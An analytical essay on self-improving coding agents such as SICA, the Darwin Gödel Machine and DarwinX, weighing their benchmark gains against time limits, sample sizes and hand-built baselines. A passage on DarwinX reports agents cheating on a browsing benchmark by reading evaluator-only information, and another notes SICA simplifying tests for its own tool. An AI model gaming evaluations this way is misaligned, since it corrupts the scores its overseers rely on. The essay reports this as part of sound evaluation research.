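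Two more tests would separate the effect of the model from that of the benchmark. The first would run the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini. The agent should gain much more than the 4.5 points it gained with Claude if the model is the main cause, and about the same if the benchmark is. The second would run the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with Claude, to show whether Claude can gain anything there from a scaffold that helped it greatly on SWE-bench.

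## What does SICA's rise from 17% to 53% measure?

SICA had five minutes to finish each SWE-bench task, so its 36-point gain reflects speed as well as skill at fixing bugs. An agent that can only overwrite whole files is slow, so the time limit probably lowered the starting score and left more room for faster editing tools to raise it.

### The run and its utility function

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), for about $7,000. They tested every version of the agent on the same 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 50 questions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems.

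SICA's developers prompted an agent to write two more benchmarks. In one, the agent being tested must edit a file from a real project until it matches a later version. In the other, the agent sees where a program uses a symbol, such as a function name, and must find the line that defines the symbol.

In each iteration, the best agent so far makes the next change. "Best" means the highest utility, a number that combines score, cost and speed:

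U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

After 300 seconds the program stops the agent and halves its utility for that problem.

Robeyns and colleagues publish average scores, costs and times, which we can use to estimate the utilities. At about $2 a problem, $7,000 pays for roughly 216 problems in each of the 16 rounds of testing. That suggests about 50 problems for each of the four benchmarks, so the estimates below weight the four scores equally. They leave out the timeout penalty because the number of timeouts is unknown.

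| | Iteration 0 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on the four benchmarks | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| Average cost per problem | $1.91 | $1.70 |
| Average time per problem | 130.2 s | 114.5 s |
| Score term | 0.249 | 0.316 |
| Cost term | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| Time term | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Approximate utility | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Nearly four-fifths of the rise comes from higher scores, and the rest comes from lower cost and time. But the weights reward speed heavily. An agent that immediately gave up on every problem would get a utility of nearly 0.5, about the same as one that solved every problem for $10 in just under 300 seconds.

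The agent from iteration 4 scored 38% on SWE-bench, more than twice the starting score. It was also slower and cost $2.70 per problem, so its estimated utility was 0.57, slightly below the starting agent's. The run may therefore have passed over an agent much better at fixing bugs.

### Five minutes per task

Suppose the model writes 70 tokens a second. Overwriting a 1,000-line file of 10,000 tokens then takes 143 seconds, nearly half the time limit. If the first fix fails its tests, a second overwrite brings the total to 286 seconds, which leaves almost no time to read the issue, find the right code or run anything. A string replacement of 60 tokens takes about a second.

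SICA's structure took time too, because the main agent had to delegate all substantive work. In the printed record of a maths problem, about 44 seconds passed before the coding sub-agent started.

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) allows far more time, with two hours and 250 steps for each SWE-bench Verified task. In SICA's printed records, the model's messages often come about 5 seconds apart, which allows about 60 in five minutes, but Anthropic's hand-built agent needed more than 100 turns for some tasks. The limit probably cuts off hard tasks more often than easy ones, since Zhou and colleagues found that the tasks a small model could solve tended to finish early.

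Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit, and to a lesser degree the cost limit, may have made the initial scores lower than expected from the model, especially on SWE-bench. They add that much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost, which SWE-bench scores don't usually reflect as strongly.

Other researchers sometimes omit this caveat when they cite the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), for example, lists SICA's 17% and 53% alongside the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores without mentioning the caveat.

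Rerunning the starting and evolved agents without the time limit would show how much the limit affects their scores. With the $10 cap per problem still in place, testing each agent on the 50 tasks would cost at most $500. If the starting agent scored 35% and the evolved agent stayed at 53%, half of the reported gain would be due to the time limit.

### The added tools

Robeyns and colleagues describe the changes for 14 of the 15 iterations. In the table, "restored" means earlier hand-built agents had a similar feature, and "refinement" means the change mainly adjusts something SICA already had.

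| Iteration | Change | SWE-bench score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17% | |
| 1 | Editor that chooses between editing methods | 14% | Restored |
| 2 | Faster overwriting tool | 17% | Refinement |
| 3 | Editing by diffs and patterns | 22% | Restored |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the agent's own diff checker | 38% | Refinement |
| 5 | Code summaries based on text search | 30% | Restored |
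| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's input | 37% | Refinement |
| 7 | Tracking of file contents to verify edits | 33% | Refinement |
| 8 | Shorter diffs in the editor's output | 27% | Refinement |
| 9 | Symbol locator based on syntax trees | 47% | Restored |
| 10 | Better routing of file-editing tasks | 46% | Refinement |
| 11 | Special handling of files above 100 KB | 44% | Refinement |
| 12 | Symbol locator that adds text search | 44% | Refinement |
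| 13 | Diffs shortened according to the code's structure | 27% | Unclear |
| 14 | Faster symbol locator | 53% | Refinement |
| 15 | Not described | 51% | |

The scores average about 18% over iterations 0 to 3, 33% over iterations 4 to 8, and 45% from iteration 9 on. Neither increase has a simple explanation.

If slow editing was the main problem, the new editing tools of iterations 1 to 3 should have raised the score at once, but it reached only 22%. The average time per problem didn't clearly fall either, going from 130 seconds to 124, 151 and 127. That average covers all four benchmarks, so it could hide faster work on SWE-bench. The editor may also have become reliable only after later fixes.

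The jump to 38% came in iteration 4, when the agent simplified the tests for one of its own tools. That change shouldn't help the agent fix bugs in Django, so either luck explains much of the jump or the agent changed more than its description of the change suggests.

The symbol locator of iteration 9 is a more plausible cause. It reads a program's syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, so it can distinguish where a function is defined from where other code only mentions its name. Robeyns and colleagues credit the locator with good improvements on the symbol benchmark and other tasks.

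Its effect was probably closer to 10 points than to the 20 suggested by the table's rise from 27% to 47%. Each iteration starts from the agent with the highest utility, which isn't necessarily the latest one. By the estimated utilities, iteration 9 started from the agent of iteration 6, which had scored 37%.

The symbol benchmark gives mixed support. Its score rose from 0.33 to 0.40 when the locator was added, but at iteration 14, when the SWE-bench score peaked, it was 0.34, slightly below the starting agent's 0.35. Robeyns and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor data, since some of the symbols belong to libraries that weren't installed.

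### Gaps that the designers had named

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) states that SICA "autonomously invented" its editor and symbol locators. The agent wrote them without a person editing the code, but "invented" overstates their novelty. Precise editing was already standard, and Aider had used syntax trees to map codebases since 2023.

The designers also knew which tools were missing. In the project's README, available in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a page from a directory of open-source software, they write that the starting agent lacks efficient file editing and developer tools such as language servers or tree-sitter, a program that builds syntax trees. (The record that shows a language server therefore probably comes from a later version of the agent.)

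The benchmarks also pointed the agent towards the same gaps. Half of them test file editing and symbol location directly, and the agent reads its results on them before choosing what to improve. If it keeps doing badly at locating symbols, a symbol locator is an obvious tool to build. The run shows that SICA can build tools for the skills it is tested on, which is useful, but it's weaker evidence that SICA can work out for itself what a coding agent needs.

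### What 50 tasks can show

With 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points for a score of 17% and 7.1 points for 53%. The 36-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance can't explain the whole rise. The size of the gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 53 points.

A test of this size provides little information about smaller differences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores on another set of 50 tasks, randomly selected from SWE-bench Verified. With the same scaffold, o4-mini at low reasoning effort tied with Claude Opus 4.1 at 54%, although the Claude run cost nearly seven times as much. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46%.

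SICA's score fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13, then rose to 53% at iteration 14. This rise is nearly three standard errors, so the agent of iteration 13 was probably worse than the ones just before and after it. Perhaps the shortened diffs left out information the model needed.

But judging by the estimated utilities, iteration 14 started from the agent of iteration 12, which scored 44%, and sped up the symbol locator that iteration 12 had introduced. The gain over that agent was 9 points, not 26, and a 9-point rise on 50 tasks could easily be chance.

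The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores. The six agents from iteration 9 on, leaving out iteration 13, averaged 47.5%. If all six were equally good, and any two of them got different results on a fifth of the tasks, the highest of their scores would still average about 53% by chance. A safer estimate for these agents is therefore 47% or 48%, a gain of about 30 points.

Even this estimate applies only to the 50 tasks used in the run. The agent studied its successes and failures on them before each change, and Robeyns and colleagues report no test on new tasks. The added tools are general enough to work on other tasks, but they could help less there.

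If each of 50 tasks counts as solved or unsolved, the score must be a multiple of 2%, so it can't be 17% or 53%. Perhaps a task solved by an agent that ran out of time earned half a point, in line with the utility function. Eight full points and one half point would give 17%. Some of the gain could then come from finishing on time rather than from solving more tasks. Or a few tasks may have failed to run and been left out of the total. The program saves the result for each problem, so publishing those files would settle the question.

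### Comparison with a hand-built agent

Anthropic's two-tool agent scored 49% on the full benchmark with the same main model. With this as the reference score, the recovered share is (49 − 17)/(53 − 17), or 89%. With the safer estimate of 47.5% for the evolved agent, it is 105%. Sampling error alone gives the 89% figure a 95% range of about 50% to 125%.

The five-minute time limit is a bigger problem for this comparison, because it applied to both SICA agents but not to Anthropic's agent. If Anthropic's agent scored 35% under the same limit, the recovered share would fall to (35 − 17)/(53 − 17), or 50%. The other half of the gain would then be beyond what that agent could achieve in five minutes.

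The evolved agent may be better than the 89% suggests, because solving about half of the tasks in five minutes each is harder than solving half with no such limit, and Anthropic didn't design its agent for speed. But the 17% understates what the starting agent could do with more time. Without scores from all three agents under the same time limit, the recovered share is only a rough guide.

### Tasks where the agent lacked little

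On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 65% to 67% at iteration 14 and 71% at iteration 15. With 50 questions, a 6-point difference is less than one standard error if the two scores are independent. The starting score was 35 points below the maximum, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the small change.

A more likely explanation is that the new tools don't help much with short programs written from scratch. Polyglot exercises are similar, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent barely improved Claude's score on them.

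Robeyns and colleagues ran a separate experiment on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both require reasoning but little or no coding. Over eight iterations, the agent added features such as a geometry specialist, a symbolic algebra tool and a component that checks answers independently, but its scores hardly improved.

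The o3-mini model alone, at high reasoning effort, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The agent system averaged 76% across the two, so the scaffold may have worsened o3-mini's results. In many runs, the main agent passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning and lowered the score.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* lists this as a "critical negative result", and Robeyns and colleagues attribute it to saturation, meaning that a scaffold adds little because the model already does well. The starting agent lacked a geometry specialist, but o3-mini evidently didn't need one.

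Saturation isn't the whole explanation, because SICA kept adding components when a simple improvement may have been available. If the sub-agent used high reasoning effort, passing every question to o3-mini and returning its answer unchanged should have raised the equally weighted average of the two benchmarks to about 83%.

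## What happens when the starting agent is stronger, or barer still?

Removing a tool from a starting agent can apparently raise its score. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks when run in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, which has a shell and a whole-file editor. It solved 59.8% of all 500 tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell.

Some later runs began from shell-only agents, and one began from a company's own product. Most gained far less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points, and their evolved agents usually scored close to a hand-built agent with the same model.

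### An agent with only a shell

The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models on equal terms. The team calls it "just a simple ReAct agent loop", in which the model alternates between reasoning and running shell commands. By default, the loop stops when the model submits its work, reaches 250 steps or has spent $3. The model has to search, read and edit code with ordinary commands such as grep and sed.

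The size of this agent depends on what people count. SWE-bench advertises it as 100 lines of Python, while the programmer Simon Willison puts it at about 9,000 (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The smaller figure presumably covers only the agent's core, since the repository contains other components.

Two sets of results show how the same loop performs with different models. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites mini-SWE-agent's published scores. The other set is from *SWE-bench Verified* (Vals AI, 2026), a leaderboard by a company that tests new models.

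| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Published score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 97.0% |

The two scores for GPT-5 differ by 4 points, although the model and the type of scaffold are the same. Settings may explain part of the difference. Vals AI sets the output limit as high as each provider allows. The SWE-bench team also warns that versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calls.

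### Is a poor editor worse than no editor?

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report the 40% in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They took the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent from its public code and made minor changes, such as a one-hour limit per task. They also mention that the SWE-bench version has functions for summarising and running a project's tests, which supports the earlier inference that people wrote these functions before the original run.

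In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the editor and raised the time limit to five hours. With only a shell, GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of the full benchmark, 13 points more than the version with the editor had scored on the 60 tasks.

The 60 tasks don't seem unusually hard. Live-SWE-agent, a system described below, solved 65.0% of them and 63.0% of all 500, apparently with GPT-5 mini both times. The longer time limit probably didn't matter much either, because GPT-5 mini takes about three minutes per task in Vals AI's runs of mini-SWE-agent. Chance is harder to rule out, since the 13-point difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points, mostly because one score is based on only 60 tasks.

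If the difference is real, the editor must have changed what the model chose to do, since the model could have ignored the editor and used the shell. That would fit the earlier suggestion that a model given an overwriting command tends to use it even when it has a safer way to edit.

Older models may not benefit in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better with only a shell in Sheoran's test than it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, although the prompts and tasks differed. Perhaps having a poor editing tool is worse than having none only for models that can edit well through the shell.

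A direct test would compare the starting agent with and without its editor on all 500 tasks. The SWE-bench team (2025) puts the cost of reproducing its GPT-5 mini results at $18, so this test might cost only a few times that amount.

An agent's score depends on more than its number of tools. Wang and colleagues' shell-only agent scored 6.6 points below mini-SWE-agent, though both used the same model and had only a shell. If the two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, that gap is about three standard errors. Differences in the prompt, limits and command handling must account for the gap, so "shell only" doesn't describe a single baseline.

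### One search method, two starting agents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closest to an experiment that varies the starting agent while keeping the search method fixed. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it builds an archive of modified agents. But it chooses a parent by pooling each agent's test results with those of all its descendants, on the theory that a mediocre agent may still produce good descendants. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a bad one early.

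The starting agent with the editor solved 24 of the 60 tasks (40%). From that agent, Wang and colleagues' method produced one that solved 34 (56.7%). They also ran the search methods of the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA from the same starting agent, with GPT-5 writing the modifications and GPT-5 mini solving the tasks. The resulting agents solved 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50.0%), although SICA's run kept hitting errors after 360 of its 800 planned tests.

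At mini-SWE-agent's rate of 59.8%, an agent would solve about 36 tasks, so a simple hand-built loop probably does at least as well as any of the three evolved agents with this model. With 59.8% as the reference score, the recovered share is 119% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 149% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's search and 198% for SICA's. These figures are rough because the reference score comes from the full benchmark.

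The second run began from the shell-only agent and tested on all 500 tasks, with a budget of 8,000 tests instead of 800. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Mini-SWE-agent's score of 59.8% recovers 80% of that gain, and Vals AI's score of 60.8% for the same agent recovers 93%. The evolved agent leads mini-SWE-agent by 1.6 or 0.6 points, depending on which score is used, and both leads are less than one standard error.

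The gain fell from 16.7 to 8.2 points when the run began from a better agent. However, Wang and colleagues also changed the tasks, the budget and the time limit, and the gain on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. The two gains differ by less than one and a half standard errors, so the experiment suggests, but doesn't establish, that better starting agents gain less.

Their follow-up on SWE-bench Lite is more convincing, because 207 of its 300 tasks are not in SWE-bench Verified and so were not used in the run. With GPT-5 mini, the shell-only starting agent solved 72 of these 207 tasks (34.8%), the evolved agent 83 (40.1%) and the hand-built SWE-agent 82 (39.6%). The recovered share is therefore 10/11, or 91%.

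The gain of 11 tasks is less than two standard errors, but it shows no sign of overfitting, since the evolved agent gained only 4 tasks on the 93 that the two benchmarks share. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design. That is fair for a one-task lead, but it also means that SWE-agent could already do nearly all of what the evolved agent gained.

Hyperagents start with a shell and a file tool, but they are even barer in one respect, because the task agent makes only one call to its model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report gains on Polyglot comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though hyperagents weren't designed specifically for coding. Similar gains don't imply similar final scores, because an agent that starts lower and gains the same amount also ends lower.

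### Building tools during the task

Xia and colleagues start with mini-SWE-agent and let the model write its own tools while it works on an issue. They add instructions for making tools to the prompt and append a reminder to each command's output to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is a script that the model can run through the shell. The agent's loop doesn't change, and the tools disappear when the task is finished.

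Many of these tools restore what hand-built agents already have, and the model often writes scripts for editing, viewing and searching files. One published example replaces text and prints a warning if the text is missing, much like the string-replacement tools discussed earlier. Other tools are specific to a single issue, such as a script that displays library records in a binary format called MARC. The script relies on the project's own code to read the files, but a general-purpose coding agent would be unlikely to include it.

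On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose by 3.2 points with GPT-5 mini, 3.4 with GPT-5, 4.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro. The average gain was 3.7 points, but Xia and colleagues took the starting scores from published results instead of rerunning mini-SWE-agent alongside their own system. Against Vals AI's scores for the same four models, the average gain would be 2.0 points, and GPT-5's score would have fallen by 0.6. Some of the gain may therefore come from differences between the test set-ups.

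A controlled comparison tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 tasks. The model solved 62% without the tool-making instructions, 64% with the instructions alone, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminders. The reminders raised the number of tools only slightly, from 2.92 to 3.28 per task. They may have led to better tools, or helped by making the model review its progress at every step. The total gain of 14 points is much larger than the 4.8-point gain on the full benchmark, which suggests that the small sample exaggerates the effect.

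The same change can lower weaker models' scores. On those 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 mini fell from 60% to 58%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Calculating the recovered share requires a hand-built agent that is better than the starting agent, and Xia and colleagues don't test one on SWE-bench Verified with the same models. They do compare Live-SWE-agent with a hand-built agent on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% and SWE-agent, which has hand-built tools for viewing and editing files, scored 43.6%. The 2.2-point lead is little more than one standard error.

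### Starting from an agent that already works well

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with mini-SWE-agent. Its main method retrains the model as well as changing the scaffold, but the paper includes two comparisons in which only the scaffold changes. The search for a better scaffold used tasks from other collections, so SWE-bench Verified still measured performance on new tasks.

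With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the starting agent averaged 61.0% over three runs. The score rose to 65.2% when the same model proposed the changes, and to 69.1% when the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 proposed them. The standard deviation between runs was less than 2 points, so the 8-point gain with Opus is hard to attribute to luck.

This is the best evidence here that automated changes can improve on a decent hand-built agent. It isn't clear how much they improve on the best hand-built agent, because Wei and colleagues report no score for a more elaborate one with this model. Claude Opus 4.8 may also have reused techniques from existing agents. The gains from the model's own proposals carried over poorly to other programming languages, with a rise of only 0.1 points on a benchmark with no Python tasks.

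In *DarwinX*, Dai, Tan and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) start with a more developed agent, the company's own coding agent, Monet. DarwinX accepts a modification only if the modified agent solves more tasks without failing too many that its parent could solve, and it can merge modifications from different lineages. Monet isn't public, so outsiders can't easily check the starting scores.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, DarwinX raised Monet's score with GPT-5.5 from 75.5% to 83.2%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 83.1% with the same model. With Codex as the reference, the recovered share is (83.1 − 75.5)/(83.2 − 75.5), or 99%.

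Monet wasn't a particularly strong starting point, either. Terminus-2, a plain agent used as a neutral baseline, had scored 78.0% with GPT-5.5, though at a higher reasoning effort. With Terminus-2 as the reference, the recovered share is only 32%, so the choice between a plain agent and a good one matters a lot.

The evolved version of Monet has seven new sets of instructions, all of which make the agent establish what a correct result would look like or check its output against real evidence. None adds an editing tool, presumably because Monet already had a good one. Anthropic's prompt already included similar advice, which was to rerun a script that reproduced the bug. The evolved agent took twice as many turns as before on the six tasks it newly solved, so part of the benefit may come from persistence.

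DarwinX could also learn from a "reference solver" that succeeded where Monet failed. Some of the improvement may therefore be recovery, with one agent's successful method rewritten as instructions for another.

Two other experiments tested the evolved agents on tasks that the search hadn't used. On 41 tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark, the number solved with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 25 to 28, while Anthropic's Claude Code solved 27. The recovered share is 2/3, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that neither difference is statistically decisive. The score on the training tasks had risen from about 50% to 100%, so most of that apparent gain didn't carry over.

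The largest gain by far was on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of 1,260 tasks on web applications. Monet was originally a coding agent, and a basic version adapted for browsing scored 43.5% with GPT-5.5. The evolved version scored 93.0%. Browser Use, a hand-built browsing agent, scored 86.1% with the same model, so it recovered 86% of the evolved version's gain over the basic one.

Part of the 49.5-point gain came from breaking fewer rules. Dai and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the agent cheats, for example by reading information meant only for the evaluator. The starting agent cheated in 293 attempts and the evolved agent in 17. If all 293 of those attempts would otherwise have passed, the starting score would have been 67%. Dai and colleagues didn't audit Browser Use in the same way, so its score may be too high for a fair comparison.

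Finally, they took the agent that had evolved on Terminal-Bench and ran it on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for another hand-built agent. But mini-SWE-agent scored 88.6% with the same model in Vals AI's test. Differences in settings could explain some of the gap, but there is no sign that the evolved agent's extra features gave it an advantage over a plain shell.

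### Do gains shrink as the starting agent improves?

The table lists the coding and terminal results and the browser result from DarwinX. The first three rows use mini-SWE-agent's score on the full benchmark because we have no score for the 60 tasks alone. A dash means we have no suitable hand-built reference with the same model.

| System or search method | Starting agent | Model solving the tasks | Tasks | Starting score | Final score | Reference score | Recovered share |
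|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Shell and whole-file editor | GPT-5 mini | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 56.7% | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | 119% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's search | Shell and whole-file editor | GPT-5 mini | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 53.3% | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | 149% |
| SICA's search | Shell and whole-file editor | GPT-5 mini | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 50.0% | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | 198% |
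| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Shell only | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | 80% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, new tasks | Shell only | GPT-5 mini | 207 from SWE-bench Lite | 34.8% | 40.1% | SWE-agent, 39.6% | 91% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Shell and whole-file editor | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% | – | – |
| Live-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 63.0% | – | – |
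| Live-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 68.4% | – | – |
| Live-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% | 75.4% | – | – |
| Live-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 74.2% | 77.4% | – | – |
| Scaffold search, own proposals | mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.0% | 65.2% | – | – |
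| Scaffold search, proposals by Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.0% | 69.1% | – | – |
| DarwinX | Monet | GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 75.5% | 83.2% | Codex, 83.1% | 99% |
| DarwinX | Monet | Claude Opus 4.8 | TerminalWorld | 61.0% | 68.3% | Claude Code, 65.9% | 67% |
| DarwinX | Monet, adapted for browsing | GPT-5.5 | WebArena-Infinity | 43.5% | 93.0% | Browser Use, 86.1% | 86% |

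Gains tend to be smaller when the starting score is higher, but the starting score alone predicts them poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine started at 40% and gained 17 points, while the browser agent started at 43.5% and gained almost 50. The gap between the starting score and that of a good hand-built agent explains this better, since it was about 20 points for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 43 for the browser agent.

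For the eight evolved agents with a reference score in the table, the gains range from 5 to 50 points, yet all eight finished within 10 points of the hand-built agent, and five finished within 4. We would expect this if most of the gain came from adding features that the starting agent lacked. It would also happen if each model had a performance limit that people and automated searches both approach, whatever features they use. Publication bias may also strengthen the pattern, because researchers have less reason to write up a run that ends far below existing agents.

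A limit in the benchmark is a less likely explanation. Live-SWE-agent's gains stayed between 3 and 5 points as the starting score rose from 60% to 74%, although the model also changed. The shell-only run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine began with 234 tasks unsolved, and Claude Opus 5 has since solved all but 15 of the 500 in a similar loop, so the run had plenty of room to improve, at least with a stronger model.

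The Huxley-Gödel Machine removed 28% of the starting agent's failures when it started with the poor editor (16.7 points out of a possible 60) and 18% when it started with only a shell (8.2 out of 46.8). If the shell-only agent gained less only because it had less room to improve, the two percentages should be about equal. The lower percentage suggests that it also had fewer defects that were easy to fix, but the 28% figure is too uncertain for us to be confident of this.

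Newer models seem to need less scaffolding. With GPT-5.5, Vals AI measured 82.6% for mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% for Codex and 76.2% for Factory's agent. With Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent scored 88.6% and Claude Code 85.8%. Codex and Claude Code took about a quarter as long per task as mini-SWE-agent, so they may have lost points by stopping sooner. Stopping sooner doesn't explain Factory's result, because its agent took almost as long as mini-SWE-agent.

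But a bad scaffold can still hurt a model that needs less scaffolding, as GPT-5 mini's 40% score in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent suggests. A newer model may gain little from a precise editor because it can already make precise edits through the shell, but it may gain a lot when a run removes or replaces a tool that leads it to overwrite whole files.

What a starting agent lacks therefore depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often made editing errors with only a shell, but a shell-only agent lacks much less for recent models. When GPT-5 mini fails in mini-SWE-agent, task difficulty seems to matter more than the tools. In Vals AI's test, it solved 79% of the tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes but 17% of those that would take one to four hours. With the same tool, Claude Opus 5 solved 98% and 90%.

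## What can a study with a weak starting agent still show, and how should it be designed?

When several search methods start from the same weak agent, the differences between their results don't depend on what hand-built agents could already do. Such a comparison therefore provides evidence about the search methods even if every feature they found was already standard. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with four versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

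### Four searches from one starting agent

Each of the other three versions changes one part of the full system's procedure. A working child is one that can still edit code.

| Version | Modifier | Agent to be modified | SWE-bench score | Gain in points | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The agent itself | Random draw favouring high scores and few offspring | 50.0% | 30.0 | 51.3% |
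| Fixed modifier | Always the starting agent | Same random draw | 39.0% | 19.0 | 32.5% |
| Best parent only | The agent itself | Always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 19.7 | Not reported |
| No archive | The agent itself | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 3.0 | 32.5% |

If all the features the methods found were already standard, the scores measure how well each method rediscovers known techniques. This is a fair test of a search method, because one that can't find string replacement when the agent badly needs it probably won't find anything new either. But success at rediscovery doesn't show that a method can find new techniques.

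The version without an archive replaces the current agent with the newest working child, even if the child scores much worse, so it can't go back after a bad change. It therefore lacks both an archive and selection by score. Zhang and colleagues treat its low score as evidence for open-ended exploration, which here means branching from many agents, including mediocre ones.

The version that always edits the best agent is a better test of that idea, because it still selects by score. It closes 16.7 points of the 27-point gap between the no-archive version and the full system, which leaves 10.3 points for branching from weaker agents. A benefit from such branching is plausible, because two agents in the final agent's ancestry scored below their parents, and a rule that always picks the top scorer would have passed over them at the time.

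### One run of each version

Zhang and colleagues report a single SWE-bench run of each version, and their only repeats are three Polyglot runs of the full system. The result of a single run depends partly on luck that testing on more tasks can't remove. For example, if the fixed-modifier run happened to get only a clumsy editor like agent 6's, it would have ended with a lower score for reasons unrelated to its modifier.

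Nobody has published how much SWE-bench results vary between whole runs. If the standard deviation is 2.3 points, as on Polyglot, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the 11-point lead over the fixed modifier is convincing. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error is 7 points, and that lead could easily be due to chance. The 27-point lead over the version without an archive is convincing in both cases.

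The best-parent version's score of 39.7% is especially uncertain. It probably comes from the smaller test set with two tasks missing, because 23 solved tasks out of 58 gives 39.7% and no whole number out of 200 does. Its standard error would then be more than 6 points.

The full run also cost more, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 each for the fixed-modifier and no-archive runs, partly because those two produced fewer working children and so had fewer agents to test. Zhang and colleagues say the fixed-modifier run's gains tapered off quickly, so more money might not have helped, but they didn't run it for longer.

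The hyperagents study has better replication, with five runs of each method. On predicting paper acceptance, the median score was 71% for the full system and zero with a fixed modifier. On designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the medians were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues find both differences statistically significant with a signed-rank test, which compares paired results. Five runs are barely enough for this test. If each pair consists of one run of each method, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and the same method scores higher in all five pairs.

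### The fixed modifier has a poor editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-modifier version, the bare starting agent makes every change. Throughout the run, it has to overwrite whole files or improvise with the shell. In the full system, agents that inherit agent 24's editor can change their code by string replacement. Part of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues credit to self-improvement may therefore come from having a usable editor.

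This explanation fits the number of working children, which was about 41 of 80 in the full system and 26 of 80 with the fixed modifier. The difference would be about 2.4 standard errors if the children were independent, but children that share a parent or a modifier are not independent.

In the no-archive version, too, only 32.5% of children worked, even though its agents modified themselves. So self-modification alone doesn't raise the share of working children. The agents also have to become better at editing, and this version's final score suggests they had barely improved.

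The modifier also has little influence on what to change, because o1 proposes the changes in both the full system and the fixed-modifier version. A better modifier can therefore help mainly by implementing proposals more reliably, and a better editor should help it do that.

The full system gained 30 points with 41 working children, and the fixed-modifier version gained 19 points with 26, so both gained about 0.73 points per working child. The close match is probably partly luck, and the no-archive version shows that working children alone don't guarantee a gain. Still, we would expect roughly similar gains per working child if self-improvement mainly increased the number of usable agents and did little to improve the quality of each change.

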